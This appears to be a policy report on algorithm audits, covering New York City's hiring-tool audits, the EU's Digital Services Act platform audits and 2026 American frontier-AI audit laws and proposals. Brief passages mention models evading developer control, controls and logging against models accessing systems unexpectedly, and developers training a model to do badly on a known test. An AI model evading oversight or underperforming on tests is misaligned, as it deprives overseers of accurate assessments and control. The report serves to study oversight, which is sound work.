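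The law has more clearly succeeded in creating a public record. Before 2023, outsiders could rarely see how commercial hiring tools treated different groups, and now researchers have figures from more than a hundred audits. The fixed formula also makes mistakes much easier to spot than if each auditor could choose a different measure. Gerchick and colleagues found tables in which the selection rate did not match the numbers of people selected and considered. In 54% of audits, at least one impact ratio was above 1, which is impossible if the auditor divides by the highest rate, as the rule requires. Dividing by a lower rate makes every group's ratio look better.

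The audit requirement does not appear to have changed in 2026, but the department has a new commissioner, Sam Levine, who previously ran consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission, and the mayor has given it more money and staff. In *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026), a November alert, the law firm WilmerHale expects tougher enforcement and advises companies to list the automated hiring tools they use. However, most of the department's initiatives described in the alert concern prices, subscriptions and customer service, and the department does not seem to have announced any fine under Local Law 144. The City Council has also ordered a study of how automated employment tools affect employees, through *Local Law No. 25* (2026).

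Illinois and Connecticut have taken different approaches from New York City's. *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions* (Cunningham and Witt, 2026) describes an Illinois law, in force since January 2026, that prohibits employers from using AI with discriminatory effects, whether or not anyone has audited it. Connecticut's new law draws on New York's but requires employers to notify applicants and employees rather than commission audits. It takes effect in October 2027 and will let courts consider an employer's testing for bias when they judge a discrimination claim. This will give employers a reason to test their software that Local Law 144 does not.

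## The EU's yearly audits of large online platforms

Under Article 37 of the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA), which regulates online platforms and search engines, an outside auditor must decide every year whether each of the largest services has complied with each of its duties. Unlike New York City's bias audit rules, which fix the calculation but set no pass mark, the DSA requires a verdict but often leaves open what compliance means. For example, platforms must suspend people who "frequently" post clearly illegal content, but the Act doesn't specify how often that is, so someone has to set a threshold before an auditor can check compliance with that duty.

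### The yearly cycle

The audits cover services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, about a tenth of the population. The European Commission designates these services, and in August 2026 it added Reddit, Roblox and (as a search engine) ChatGPT (Peers, *Digital Services Act*, 2026). The audited period starts four months after designation, and the first report is due within a year of that start, so the first audit of ChatGPT should be complete around the end of 2027.

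Each platform hires and pays its own auditor. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/436* (2024) sets the rules for the audits. Before an audit starts, the platform must describe its internal controls and hand over the benchmarks it uses to check its own compliance. It must then give the auditor access to all the data needed for the audit, and to its staff, premises, IT systems and testing environments. The platform may not influence the auditor's choice of tests or samples.

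The auditor must reach reasonable assurance, the stronger of the two levels accountants use. For each duty, it concludes "positive", "positive with comments" or "negative", and one negative conclusion makes the overall opinion negative. If the auditor cannot reach a conclusion, it must explain why.

Unless the overall opinion is positive, the auditor also recommends improvements. The platform then has a month to set out how it will make them or justify not doing so. It must publish the audit report within three months of the audit's completion, according to EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database. The Commission, which can impose penalties, treats the audits as one of several sources of information.

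### Results of the first two rounds

The first audit reports appeared in late 2024 and covered 19 services. Three large accounting firms, EY, KPMG and Deloitte, audited 17 of them. Holznagel's *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits* (2025) lists EY as the auditor of Facebook, Instagram, YouTube, Pinterest and Snapchat, KPMG of TikTok, and Deloitte of LinkedIn. Two smaller firms, FTI Consulting and Holistic AI, audited X and Wikipedia respectively, according to Tech Policy Press' *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act's First Risk Assessments*.

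All the 2024 audit reports except Wikipedia's contained negative conclusions, according to Compact's *Navigating the next phase of the Digital Services Act*. In 2025, 23 services published reports, and 19 of them received negative overall opinions. Stripchat, an adult webcam site, received a positive opinion, Snapchat received a positive one with comments, and Facebook and Instagram received no overall opinion. Two newly designated services, Temu and XNXX, had not published a report by December 2025.

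These verdicts sound worse than the findings behind them because a platform must pass on every duty to avoid a negative overall opinion. Deloitte's *Spotlight on Year 1 DSA Audit Outcomes* counts 178 obligations in the first round, though some apply only to marketplaces. KPMG's *Analysis of the 2024/2025 Digital Services Act audit reports* (2026) found that negative conclusions on individual duties fell from 11% to 6% between the two rounds, while positive ones rose from 72% to 79%. KPMG is one of the auditors, and its percentages seem to leave out duties on which auditors reached no conclusion, including some where compliance is most in doubt.

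The 2025 results varied considerably by duty:

| Duty | Negative | No conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Tell people who report illegal content what the platform decided and how to challenge it | 43% | 19% |
| Tell people who complain about a moderation decision the outcome | 24% | 0% |
| Protect minors' privacy, safety and security | 10% | 14% |
| Reduce systemic risks | 9% | 17% |
| Assess systemic risks | 5% | 18% |
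| Give researchers access to public data | 0% | 24% |
| Let users choose between recommendation options | 0% | 0% |

Auditors most often failed platforms on duties that are already close to testable criteria, such as telling people about a decision in time. They rarely failed platforms on duties concerning "systemic risks", which are much harder to define because they include harm to elections, public health and fundamental rights. On those duties, auditors often added comments or reached no conclusion.

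Comparisons between platforms are less reliable. Wikipedia had no negative conclusions in 2024 and the highest share of negative conclusions of any service in 2025, but one failure could count several times because its auditor gave one opinion per article of the Act and KPMG counted that opinion for every duty in the article. X's auditor gave a negative overall opinion because so many of X's duties were under investigation, although it had reached no negative conclusion on any of them. The delegated regulation allows a negative overall opinion only if the auditor has reached a negative conclusion on at least one duty. Facebook and Instagram were in much the same position as X, but their auditor gave no overall opinion.

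### How EY and KPMG audited the same duty

Recommender systems determine which posts or videos each user sees. Under Article 27(3), a platform that offers several ways of ranking content must let users select and change their preferred option at any time. *Beyond the Checkbox* (Solarova, Mesarčík and colleagues, 2026) compares how EY and KPMG audited this duty in the first round.

| Audit | What the auditor looked for | What could still be wrong |
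|---|---|---|
| EY on Facebook and Instagram | The setting exists and is easy to reach | The setting has no effect |
| EY on YouTube | Recommendations change when the user changes the setting | The effect is tiny or stops after an update |
| KPMG on TikTok | The setting alters recommendations throughout the audited period | The effect is tiny |

EY therefore applied two different criteria to the same sentence of law in the same year. KPMG's criterion was the most demanding, and KPMG reported that it could not get enough evidence about all the changes TikTok had made to its systems. Solarova and colleagues found that TikTok received negative conclusions where its auditor admitted that it lacked evidence, while other platforms received better conclusions on claims that were no easier to verify. Platforms that want a good result have an incentive to prefer auditors with less demanding criteria.

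If KPMG based its negative conclusion only on missing evidence, the conclusion also fits the delegated regulation poorly, because a negative conclusion requires reasonable assurance that the platform broke the rule. An auditor who lacks the evidence should reach no conclusion and explain why.

Solarova and colleagues read only the public versions of four reports, and the confidential annexes may describe more thorough tests. But at least one apparent problem needed only a simple test. Article 38 requires the largest platforms to offer recommendations that do not rely on profiling the user. Campaigners had complained that Facebook and Instagram did not keep this setting after a user chose it, and Holznagel points out that EY did not mention the problem. A criterion could require the platform to keep the user's choice until the user changes it. An auditor could test that on a phone by choosing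 the option, closing the app and opening it again.

### Benchmarks written by the platform

According to Holznagel, EY mostly took its criteria for Facebook from the text of each duty, adding the definitions that Facebook's owner, Meta, had adopted where they existed. Under its contract with Meta, EY would not give opinions on legal interpretation, and EY stated in its assurance report that Meta was responsible for defining ambiguous terms. Meta defined "without undue delay" as 72 hours in one provision on complaints, and "frequently" as seven violations in a year, after which it blocks the offender for 24 hours. Holznagel found no case in which EY called one of Meta's definitions inadequate.

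The Act also bans advertising based on profiling when a platform knows "with reasonable certainty" that a user is a minor. EY's audit of Meta relied on the age that users state, so a child who enters an adult's date of birth counts as an adult.

Holznagel argues that auditors must interpret the Act themselves, because Article 37 requires them to assess compliance with the law and not with the platform's reading of it. This is right in principle, but the delegated regulation gives auditors a better excuse for deferring to the platform than Holznagel allows, because it bases the audit criteria on the platform's benchmarks. If a platform meets its benchmark but the auditor doubts the benchmark, the prescribed conclusion is "positive with comments". A cautious auditor could read this to mean that Facebook would still pass if it raised its threshold from seven violations to seventy. But every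 positive conclusion must also state that the platform complied with the duty, so a bolder auditor could reject the benchmark.

FTI was bolder in its audit of X, running readability tests to judge whether X's terms were in plain language and disclosing the benchmark it used. Even the platforms' own benchmarks are useful once public, because regulators and campaigners can now argue that allowing seven violations a year is too lenient.

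### Little testing of algorithms

In its report on YouTube, EY declined to give "any form of assurance on the design, operation, and monitoring of the algorithmic systems". It explained that algorithms may not work consistently as intended and may carry their programmers' biases. KPMG and Deloitte included similar disclaimers. Holznagel calls this a white flag. EY's explanation is an odd reason not to examine the algorithms, since auditors should test whether they work as intended.

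Under the delegated regulation, auditors must analyse algorithmic systems, but they have to test them only if they have reasonable doubts or consider a test necessary. The preamble suggests adversarial testing, collecting data from the live service, and recomputing the platform's accuracy figures. The first auditors worked under the accountants' standard ISAE 3000, and Solarova and colleagues argue that its methods suit systems that stay the same between checks. They propose simulating users and recording what the algorithm shows them.

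In 2024, 13% to 25% of auditors' conclusions on the recommender duties were negative, but by 2025 auditors had stopped failing platforms on them. These duties mainly require platforms to explain their systems and offer settings. Possible harm from recommendations falls under the systemic risk duties, where auditors mostly checked procedures, as Albert found in *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?* (2025). For example, platforms must assess systemic risks before launching a feature likely to have a critical impact on those risks. At least three auditors recommended clearer internal policies on when to do this, but did not say whether any feature already launched should have been assessed.

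KPMG sees the many comments on these duties as a sign that auditors need more guidance. That is a reasonable reply to the charge of timidity, but it doesn't explain why FTI reached firmer conclusions with the same guidance.

### Withholding conclusions during investigations

The Commission can investigate a platform while an auditor is auditing the same duties. In the first round, EY reached no conclusion on 14 of Facebook's duties for this reason. EY, KPMG, Deloitte and BDO belong to the European Contact Group, an industry coalition. In a position paper, the group advised auditors to withhold a conclusion in many such cases. It argues that the Commission may have important evidence that the auditor has not seen. Albert suspects that auditors also fear legal trouble if the Commission later contradicts them.

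In that round, auditors reached no conclusion on whether four platforms, including AliExpress, had met their main systemic-risk duties. The Commission later fined AliExpress €550 million. It found that the company's system for detecting illegal products did not work properly and that sellers could easily evade its checks by listing products in the wrong category, as datalawgy reports in *DSA tracker #10*. An auditor with access to a testing environment could have tested for this evasion by putting a few dummy listings in the wrong category.

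FTI did reach conclusions on the duties that the Commission was investigating X over, and some were negative. It found that X had not properly assessed how its recommender system and advertising affect systemic risks. X said it had carried out a separate assessment of risks from its use of data, but never produced it. X refused to follow the recommendations, citing the investigation and the chance that the Commission would disagree with FTI. It then replaced FTI with BDO, which withheld its conclusions on the duties under investigation.

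The auditors' argument is stronger for withholding positive conclusions than negative ones. A platform could use a mistaken "positive" in its defence, so an auditor who suspects that the Commission knows more is right to be careful. But X failed to show its auditor a document, and nothing in the Commission's files would change that. Auditors could withhold only the positive conclusions and still report the failures they find. Holznagel would end the practice altogether, since Article 37 contains no exception for duties under investigation.

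The Commission does not seem to have answered these criticisms in public. Albert noted in December 2025 that the Commission had not formally addressed the withheld conclusions. On 4 December 2026, it opened a call for evidence for its evaluation of the whole Act, which it aims to finish by November 2027. Its *Commission seeks feedback on Digital Services Act* lists several provisions the Commission will examine, but not the audits.

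### Common criteria since the first round

Auditors now have something close to a shared standard for judging how platforms protect minors. In July 2025 the Commission published non-binding guidelines that treat self-declared age as insufficient and call for platforms with high-risk content to verify users' ages. Scott and Jahangir found in *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports* (2026) that most companies compared their measures with the guidelines in the third round of reports, though not all of those reports were out by early December. In its report, Pornhub argued that site-wide age checks would drive people to less safe sites and threaten adults' privacy. FTI rejected the argument and failed Pornhub on the duty to protect minors for the second year in a row.

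Voluntary codes have supplied criteria for other subjects. Auditors must check a platform's commitments under the codes of conduct on hate speech and disinformation, and measure any performance indicators in them. Five of the seven platforms that had signed the hate speech code included results in their 2025 audits.

No comparable criteria seem to exist for recommender systems or for most systemic risks. According to Scott's *Assessing What an EU Report Says About Systemic Risks* (2025), regulators have identified the risks that recur in the platforms' reports. This helps auditors decide where to look, but it doesn't establish how much a platform must do about what they find. The Commission could support a voluntary standard for the audits or revise the delegated regulation, as Holznagel proposes. Revision would be more direct, because the Commission could stop basing the criteria on each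 platform's own benchmarks.

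## Frontier AI audits required before common criteria exist

In 2026, American governments began to ask for outside audits of the companies that build frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. The auditors of online platforms could at least work from a statute full of specific duties. Auditors of frontier developers have much less to go on, because none of the new American measures establishes how dangerous a model may be or how good its safeguards must be. The deadlines fall in this order:

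| Date | What is due |
|---|---|
| 1 November 2026 | Virginia: a study of whether to set up a system of private AI verifiers |
| 31 December 2026 | White House Accord: six companies hire outside auditors |
| 31 January 2027 | White House Accord: the companies have minimum internal standards for their safety controls |
| 1 January 2028 | Illinois: yearly audits of large developers begin |
| 1 January 2028 | California: criteria for choosing "independent verification organizations" |
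| 1 January 2029 | California: a register of AI auditors, and a ban on unregistered ones |

California's officials must consider existing standards when they write their criteria, but those criteria are for judging auditors. The table lists no deadline for a common test that a model or its developer could fail.

### Illinois's yearly audit

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) passed the state Senate 52–5 and the House 110–0, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026). Governor JB Pritzker signed it on 6 July 2026, although the Trump administration opposes state laws that regulate AI developers. California and New York already have similar rules on transparency and incident reports. Only Illinois also requires an independent audit, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026).

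The audit duty applies to "large frontier developers". These are companies that have trained, or started training, a model using more than 10²⁶ calculations and that, together with their affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. A well-funded start-up with little revenue would not need an audit, however capable its model was.

The Act deals only with catastrophic risk, meaning a single incident that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or destroy more than $1 billion of property. The incident must also involve a model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user. Auditors will therefore not check whether a chatbot discriminates or harms its users one at a time.

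From 1 January 2028, each large developer must write, publish and follow a "frontier AI framework". The framework covers ten subjects, including the capabilities that would make a model potentially catastrophic, the safeguards the developer would then apply, and the risks of using its models internally. The developer must also publish a summary of its risk assessments whenever it releases a new model.

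The auditor checks compliance only with the section of the Act that contains these duties. The duties to report serious incidents within 72 hours and to protect whistleblowers are in other sections, so a developer could neglect them and still get a clean audit report. Levi and colleagues describe the audit too broadly, as covering the Act's obligations in general.

Auditors must follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices". The phrase comes from financial auditing, where it refers to rules on planning an audit and gathering evidence. Those rules do not define what makes a frontier model safe. An auditor must also have experience employing or contracting with experts in frontier model safety. Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and the developer may not make the auditor's payment depend on the audit's results.

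The developer must give the auditor all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of what it has published. The developer may restrict note-taking and copying, and may require the auditor to read documents on its premises. The Act does not expressly mention access to the models, so an auditor who wanted to test one might have to argue that it counts as necessary material.

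The auditor reports whether the developer has "substantially complied", a term the Act does not define. The auditor also describes any material deviations, assesses the developer's internal controls and discloses its own methods and conflicts of interest. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the state's emergency management agency and the Attorney General.

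The developer may redact the report as needed to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, as long as it describes and justifies the redactions where it can. The two authorities can ask for access to the report, but the Act lets the developer keep its redactions even then. Officials enforcing the law could therefore have to judge a developer on a report that the developer has edited.

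Only the Attorney General can sue a developer for skipping the audit or not following its own framework. The civil penalty is up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. For a company just above the revenue threshold, $1 million is about 0.2% of annual revenue.

The framework and audit duties start on the same day, so an auditor hired in January 2028 would have almost no record of compliance under the Act to examine. The Act also sets no deadline for finishing an audit. Levi and colleagues suggest that developers run a trial audit before the audit duty begins, which would at least show whether they keep the right records.

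### What an audit against a developer's own framework can show

Without common criteria, Illinois uses each developer's own commitments as the audit standard. Auditors can apply these now because they are already written in the developer's framework, and the developer can't easily object that they are unreasonable.

Suppose developer A promises in its framework to test every model on a simulated company network before release, and to withhold any model that breaks in without human help in more than one of twenty attempts. The auditor can read the test logs, compare their dates with the release date, and find out who approved the release. If the model broke in three times and the company released it anyway, the company violated its framework. Before such audits, outsiders would have had to rely on the company's claim that it had run the tests.

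Developer B promises in its framework only to "consider cyber risks before release and apply appropriate safeguards". Its model also breaks in on three of twenty attempts. The company holds a minuted meeting, decides that its existing safeguards are appropriate and releases the model. An auditor could well conclude that B has complied, although its model is as dangerous as that of the developer that made a precise promise and failed its audit.

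This gives developers a reason to write vague frameworks, and they can also weaken a framework that has become inconvenient. Illinois requires a developer to publish any material change, with a justification, within 30 days. Developer A could raise its limit to five break-ins out of twenty, release the model the next day, and publish the change four weeks later. The auditor would need to establish which version was in force at release, and might have to find that Developer A had complied.

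A framework would violate the Act if it omitted one of the ten subjects, and arguably also if it contained no real protocols for reducing catastrophic risk. But the Act requires a developer to describe how it "approaches" each subject, without requiring any particular threshold or safeguard. The auditor's recommendations concern how the developer can better comply with the Act, not whether the framework is strict enough.

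The EU's platform audits have the same weakness where the platform supplies the benchmark. Meta, for example, decided that seven violations a year counted as "frequently". Publication helps in both cases. Once A and B have both published their frameworks, a journalist or a rival can ask B why it has no limit. An auditor's finding that B complied does not explain the missing limit, and it is not a judgement on the model's safety.

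### California and the choice of auditors

Under California's SB 813, which Governor Gavin Newsom approved on 9 September 2026, the state's Government Operations Agency designates AI auditors as expert in assessing AI risks. The law calls these auditors independent verification organizations (IVOs). By 1 January 2028 the agency must publish its application requirements and its criteria for designating IVOs, and develop procedures for suspending them. It must also convene working groups that include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies.

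Under the enacted text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), each applicant for IVO designation proposes the benchmarks, metrics and methods it would use, and the agency considers whether the applicant has the expertise and independence to do the work. Two state-designated IVOs could therefore assess the same model with quite different tests.

No developer has to hire an IVO. SB 813 gives IVOs no right of access to a developer's systems and does not require anyone to publish audit results. An IVO must send the agency and the legislature a yearly report summarising its standards and methods. If a model harms somebody and the matter goes to court, an audit that followed a standard identified under the law is "relevant to, but not conclusive of," the case.

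Earlier versions would have given developers more reason to volunteer. One draft let the Attorney General designate private bodies to certify AI models. If a certified model injured somebody, the court would have presumed its developer had taken reasonable care unless the injured person showed otherwise, according to CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026). The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *Multistakeholder regulatory organizations* (2025), an analysis of the March 2025 version, described the protection as "civil immunity". Several certifiers would have competed to sell this valuable protection, and developers would have had an obvious reason to choose the least demanding certifier.

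Legislators later replaced that plan with a state commission. According to a California Assembly committee's analysis, the commission would have published minimum standards for compliance with California law and advanced standards that reflected emerging best practice. These could have become common criteria for frontier audits, at least in California. Legislators dropped the commission too, but kept the procedure for choosing verifiers.

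AB 1405, which became law on the same day, creates the register. From 1 January 2029, nobody may offer, sell or conduct a "covered AI audit" in California without registering. SB 813 defines such an audit as one that assesses the controls, processes or systems an AI system needs in order to comply with state law. This could also include an audit of CV-screening software, because the definition is not limited to frontier models.

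Registered auditors must give the auditee a signed report and may not negotiate for a job with the auditee during the audit. They also may not audit a company if they have an interest that would reasonably be expected to impair their independence. Members of the public can report misconduct, and the agency can remove an auditor from the register or refer the case to the Attorney General. Licensed accountants who meet certain conditions are exempt from some of these rules, according to the official digest in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). The state's accountancy board would investigate complaints about them.

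The California Chamber of Commerce opposed an earlier version of AB 1405. According to Citizen Portal's account of the hearing, its representative called the bill "premature" because AI auditing lacked objective standards, and warned that a register without them would encourage audits of questionable quality. The Chamber represents businesses that might have to pay for audits and so have an interest in delaying them, but its objection has some merit. The register will give buyers useful evidence that an auditor has paid a fee and accepted rules on independence, but it won't show whether the auditor's tests are any good.

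### Virginia's study of licensing

As introduced, Virginia's HB 797 would have let verification organisations apply to a state agency for a licence, according to VPAP's *HB797* (2026). The bill that became law in April 2026 orders only a study. The Virginia General Assembly's *An Act to direct the Joint Commission on Technology and Science* (2026) directs the commission to study whether a framework for such organisations would be feasible and what effect it would have. The organisations would assess whether AI models and applications follow best practices for preventing injury and property damage.

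The commission must consider, among other things, how large the risks are, whether anyone can measure them, what standards already exist, what other states do and what a framework would cost. It looks at licensing only if it first recommends a framework. This order makes sense because a state that cannot find measurable criteria has little basis for deciding who is competent to apply them. Legislators budgeted $25,000 for the work.

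HB 797 imposes no duties on developers or auditors. The Transparency Coalition, an advocacy group, expects a licensing bill in early 2027 if the study goes as intended (*These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*). The group campaigns for such laws and gave legislators its views on the Illinois and California bills.

### The White House Accord

The federal government has relied on voluntary commitments. In the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, released on 29 September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX promised to monitor risks, set up internal controls, and bring in outside auditors or evaluators to assess whether the controls work. An independent committee of each company's board is supposed to oversee the findings.

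The Accord had no deadlines until 3 December, when the administration's AI task force and the companies agreed on some. By the end of the year, each company is to form an internal safety team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. It then has until 31 January 2027 to put minimum internal standards for those controls in place, and will "aim" to hold a board committee meeting on compliance by then. Stan (2026) notes in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

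The deadline for hiring an auditor falls a month before the deadline for the standards. The gap itself is harmless because an auditor could easily spend the month planning, but a company without standards may well ask its auditor to help write them. The auditor would then be checking its own work. ISO/IEC 17065 bars certification bodies from that kind of consultancy, but the Accord seems to have no such rule. The standards are also "internal", so the six companies could end up with six different sets.

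The auditors may not carry out audits in the usual sense. According to the White House's statement, quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, the companies are to hire an auditor "to monitor model safety", which could mean watching for problems without reaching a finding on any particular requirement. The statement is a little more specific about the controls, which should ensure that models "do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways".

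A drafter could turn that phrase into a criterion: "The company shall keep a list of the systems each model may access, log every attempt to reach any other system, and investigate each attempt within 24 hours." The Accord does not require anyone to adopt such a criterion, but if a company did, its auditor could test it by checking the list, the logs and the investigations.

Auditors have made the most direct criticism. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, criticises the Accord for not defining who is qualified to assess a developer, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two developers could then meet the same commitment with assessments of very different rigour. Avani Desai runs Schellman, which sells accredited AI assurance, and she proposes remedies including minimum qualifications and, where appropriate, accreditation. Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies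 for a living* (2026), a commentary tagged with the name of the audit firm A-LIGN, likewise calls for rules for auditors. Its summary gives a commercial reason, that a credible market protects auditors who do the work properly "from being undercut by those who don't".

Established audit firms would gain from entry requirements that they already meet, but they are right that the published wording leaves a gap. A company could satisfy it by hiring a firm that had designed the company's controls, or one that had never examined an AI model. Illinois's rules on competence and financial interests are short, but they would exclude at least the second firm. The Accord also seems unlikely to replace the Illinois audit. Illinois lets developers follow a federal law, regulation or guidance document instead of its own Act only if the federal alternative requires independent audits that are at least roughly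 as strict.

### The proposal in *Frontier AI Auditing*

*Frontier AI Auditing* appeared in January 2026, before any of these measures became law, and proposes a far more demanding system. Miles Brundage of AVERI led 47 other contributors. Some work for organisations that could benefit from more auditing, such as UL Solutions, which sells testing and certification, and the AI Underwriting Company, which created a certificate for AI agents. Contributors did not necessarily endorse every claim.

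The proposed audits cover four kinds of risk:

- deliberate misuse of a model, for example in a cyberattack
- unintended behaviour, such as pursuing the wrong goal
- theft of models or user data
- social effects such as addiction to AI or the encouragement of self-harm

This is much broader than the Illinois Act, which covers neither addiction nor most ordinary errors. The auditor would also examine the whole company, because a model can cause harm before anyone outside the company uses it. For example, a developer might test its public chatbot carefully but give a more capable internal model free access to the company's servers, and an auditor who looked only at the chatbot would miss the larger risk.

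For each kind of risk, the auditor would verify the company's claims and compare its practices with its own policies, the applicable regulations and the industry's best practices. If most developers set a numerical limit on break-ins, the comparison with best practices could let the auditor report that developer B has none. This works only once the industry's practices are good and reasonably uniform, and an auditor would struggle to fail a company that is no worse than its competitors.

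The proposal has four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which indicate how much confidence an audit's conclusions deserve:

| Level | Evidence and scope | Recommended use |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Relies heavily on information from the company and mostly concerns a particular system | Baseline for all frontier AI |
| AAL-2 | Uses more non-public information, relies less on the company's statements and considers risks across the company | Near-term goal for the most advanced developers |
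| AAL-3 | Takes fewer assumptions for granted and covers all relevant systems and processes | Not yet feasible |
| AAL-4 | Can rule out materially significant deception by the company | Not yet feasible |

AAL-1 matches the best current practice. An AAL-1 auditor might read developer A's report of its twenty break-in tests and question the engineers. At AAL-2, the auditor could look at the original logs and how the company decides on releases. Neither audit would necessarily reveal that engineers had run the test forty times and deleted the worst half, which is the kind of deception an AAL-4 audit should be able to rule out. Depending on the level, the evidence might include training records, the allocation of computing power, governance records and the model's internal workings.

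The Illinois Act does not specify an assurance level. Its broad right to materials and its assessment of internal controls resemble AAL-2, but an auditor who mostly accepted the company's explanations could probably still satisfy the Act. Auditors would help readers by stating a level in their reports anyway.

*Frontier AI Auditing* would have auditors define metrics and criteria themselves instead of accepting the company's choices. Audits would follow a standard process, but auditors could choose the methods and widen the scope if they found something suspicious. They would need to protect the criteria against gaming, since a developer that knew the exact break-in test could train its model to do badly on it. They would also have to make sure that each test measures what it is supposed to and resembles how people use the model.

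That last condition is hard to meet. In *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026), the Center for Democracy and Technology, an American civil liberties group, calls it "notoriously difficult" to build evaluations that reliably measure what assessors want. It adds that assessors cannot easily predict how people will use a system, and that experts agree little on the main risks or how they might arise. A committee that wrote detailed common criteria today could therefore lock in the wrong tests for years.

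Letting auditors write the criteria avoids that delay but raises ForHumanity's objection that an auditor should not set the rules of the audit. *Frontier AI Auditing* addresses this by proposing a non-profit that would audit the auditors, modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which oversees the auditors of companies listed in the United States. The government would give final approval to the body's standards, and the body could punish poor auditors, for instance by revoking their accreditation. None of the American measures of 2026 creates such a body, though California's agency will have a weak form of the power to punish auditors, since it will be able to suspend an IVO.

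### Private verifiers or state inspectors

A state can license private verifiers to examine frontier developers or send its own inspectors. *Frontier AI Auditing* favours private auditors partly because governments may lack the expertise, capacity and agility. New York City's experience with hiring software supports this concern, because city officials missed most of the potential violations that the State Comptroller's staff found. Checking an impact ratio is also far easier than judging whether a model could help with a biological weapon.

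Private verifiers can also try different methods at the same time. California's approach allows this because each IVO proposes its own benchmarks and the agency must keep revising its criteria. If one IVO found a much better way to test for dangerous capabilities, the agency could expect the others to adopt it. The first Illinois audit reports might also help, although they will come after California's deadline for its first set of criteria.

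The main argument for state inspectors is that they do not need the developer as a client. A verifier that fails a developer may lose the contract, and only a handful of other large frontier developers could replace that client. Illinois and California both prohibit payment that depends on the result, but neither stops a developer from hiring a different verifier the year after a failed audit. The state can also give inspectors legal powers to demand evidence and start penalty proceedings. Illinois could fund inspections by charging large developers, as it already does for the cost of administering its Act.

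Licensing gives the state some control over private verifiers because it can revoke their licences. But to revoke a licence for poor work, officials need a standard for good work and a way to see what the verifier did. Otherwise they can punish only obvious misconduct, such as lying on the application. A licence without such checks might do harm, because buyers could take it as the state's opinion of the model. California's agency must publish a disclaimer to prevent this.

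Private audits, with state inspectors rechecking a sample, seem the best choice while criteria are still developing. The private auditors would supply most of the expertise, and the state would need only enough specialists to repeat some of the work and identify auditors who had been too lenient. Illinois could move towards this by giving its officials the unredacted audit reports and the auditors' working papers. The Act already exempts both from public disclosure if the state obtains them. The emergency management agency must publish its first report on frontier safety, including any recommended amendments to the Act, by 1 January 2029, and could propose this access there.

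## Who may audit, and who pays them

In most places anyone can offer to audit an algorithm, but a certificate with legal standing usually has to come from an organisation that a public authority has recognised. Recognition depends on what the organisation's auditors know and on its ties to the companies it audits.

### Accreditation and designation

A certification body that wants to issue GDPR certificates in France applies to COFRAC, the accreditation body. The *Accreditation Requirements* of CNIL, the French data protection regulator, require it to prove its independence, including with evidence about its financing, and to show that it has no "relevant connection" with the clients it assesses. The audit fee evidently does not count as such a connection, since every certification body charges its clients.

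If the application passes a first review, the body may start certifying at once and has twelve months to obtain the accreditation. Its clients must agree to let CNIL and COFRAC observe their audits. If COFRAC later suspends the accreditation, the body must stop issuing certificates but keep checking those it has issued. If COFRAC revokes it, those certificates stay valid for six months while the clients move to another body. This is fair to the clients, but during that time the public relies on the work of an auditor that has lost its accreditation.

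Under the AI Act, each member state designates its own notified bodies. A body can support its application with an accreditation certificate. Notified bodies must be independent of the providers they assess and may not do consultancy work that would compromise that independence.

There seems to be no reliable count of the notified bodies designated so far. The European Union conceded, when it postponed the Act's duties, that member states were late in setting up their arrangements for conformity assessment. Germany's upper house did not clear the law implementing the Act until July 2026, according to *KI-MIG*, a statement by TÜV-Verband, the association of German testing bodies. The delay matters little to the CV company, which is allowed to assess itself, but makers of biometric software may have few assessors to choose from.

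### What an auditor has to know

The most detailed competence rules for AI auditors are in ISO/IEC's *Requirements for bodies providing audit and certification of artificial intelligence management systems* (2025), known as ISO/IEC 42006. It applies to bodies that certify companies against ISO/IEC 42001, the standard for managing AI. Each auditor needs:

- education or training equivalent to a university degree
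- four years of full-time work in information technology or data protection, and at least one year of work related to AI systems
- 24 hours of training that covers auditing AI management systems
- ten days of auditing, or three audits of management systems, in the past five years, partly under a more experienced auditor

An audit team leader must have taken part in at least three complete management system audits, under someone who has carried out at least three audits against ISO/IEC 42001. Few people can have met that condition when this rule was published in July 2025, so for a transition period ISO/IEC accept experience with ISO/IEC 27001, the information security standard.

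One year of AI-related work is not much experience, and someone who spent it buying chatbots for a bank could arguably qualify. To compensate, the standard requires every member of the team to know something about AI, and the team as a whole to understand machine learning methods, data quality and bias. A team of four could therefore depend on one person who understands how the CV software was trained. The certification body may not outsource the audit, but it can bring in individual outside experts.

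These rules suit audits of management systems, in which the team mostly examines procedures and records. They set no minimum experience for people who test the software itself.

ForHumanity also certifies individual auditors. Candidates take online courses, score at least 70% on the quizzes and pass a supervised closed-book exam. Only a certification body that employs such auditors and holds a ForHumanity licence may issue ForHumanity certificates. The exam can show that candidates know the law and the criteria, but they do not have to work under an experienced auditor before being certified. ForHumanity says only that it may require apprenticeships later.

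### Keeping advice apart from audit

A company that wants a consultant's help before its first audit will look for a firm that knows what auditors check, and that firm may well carry out audits itself.

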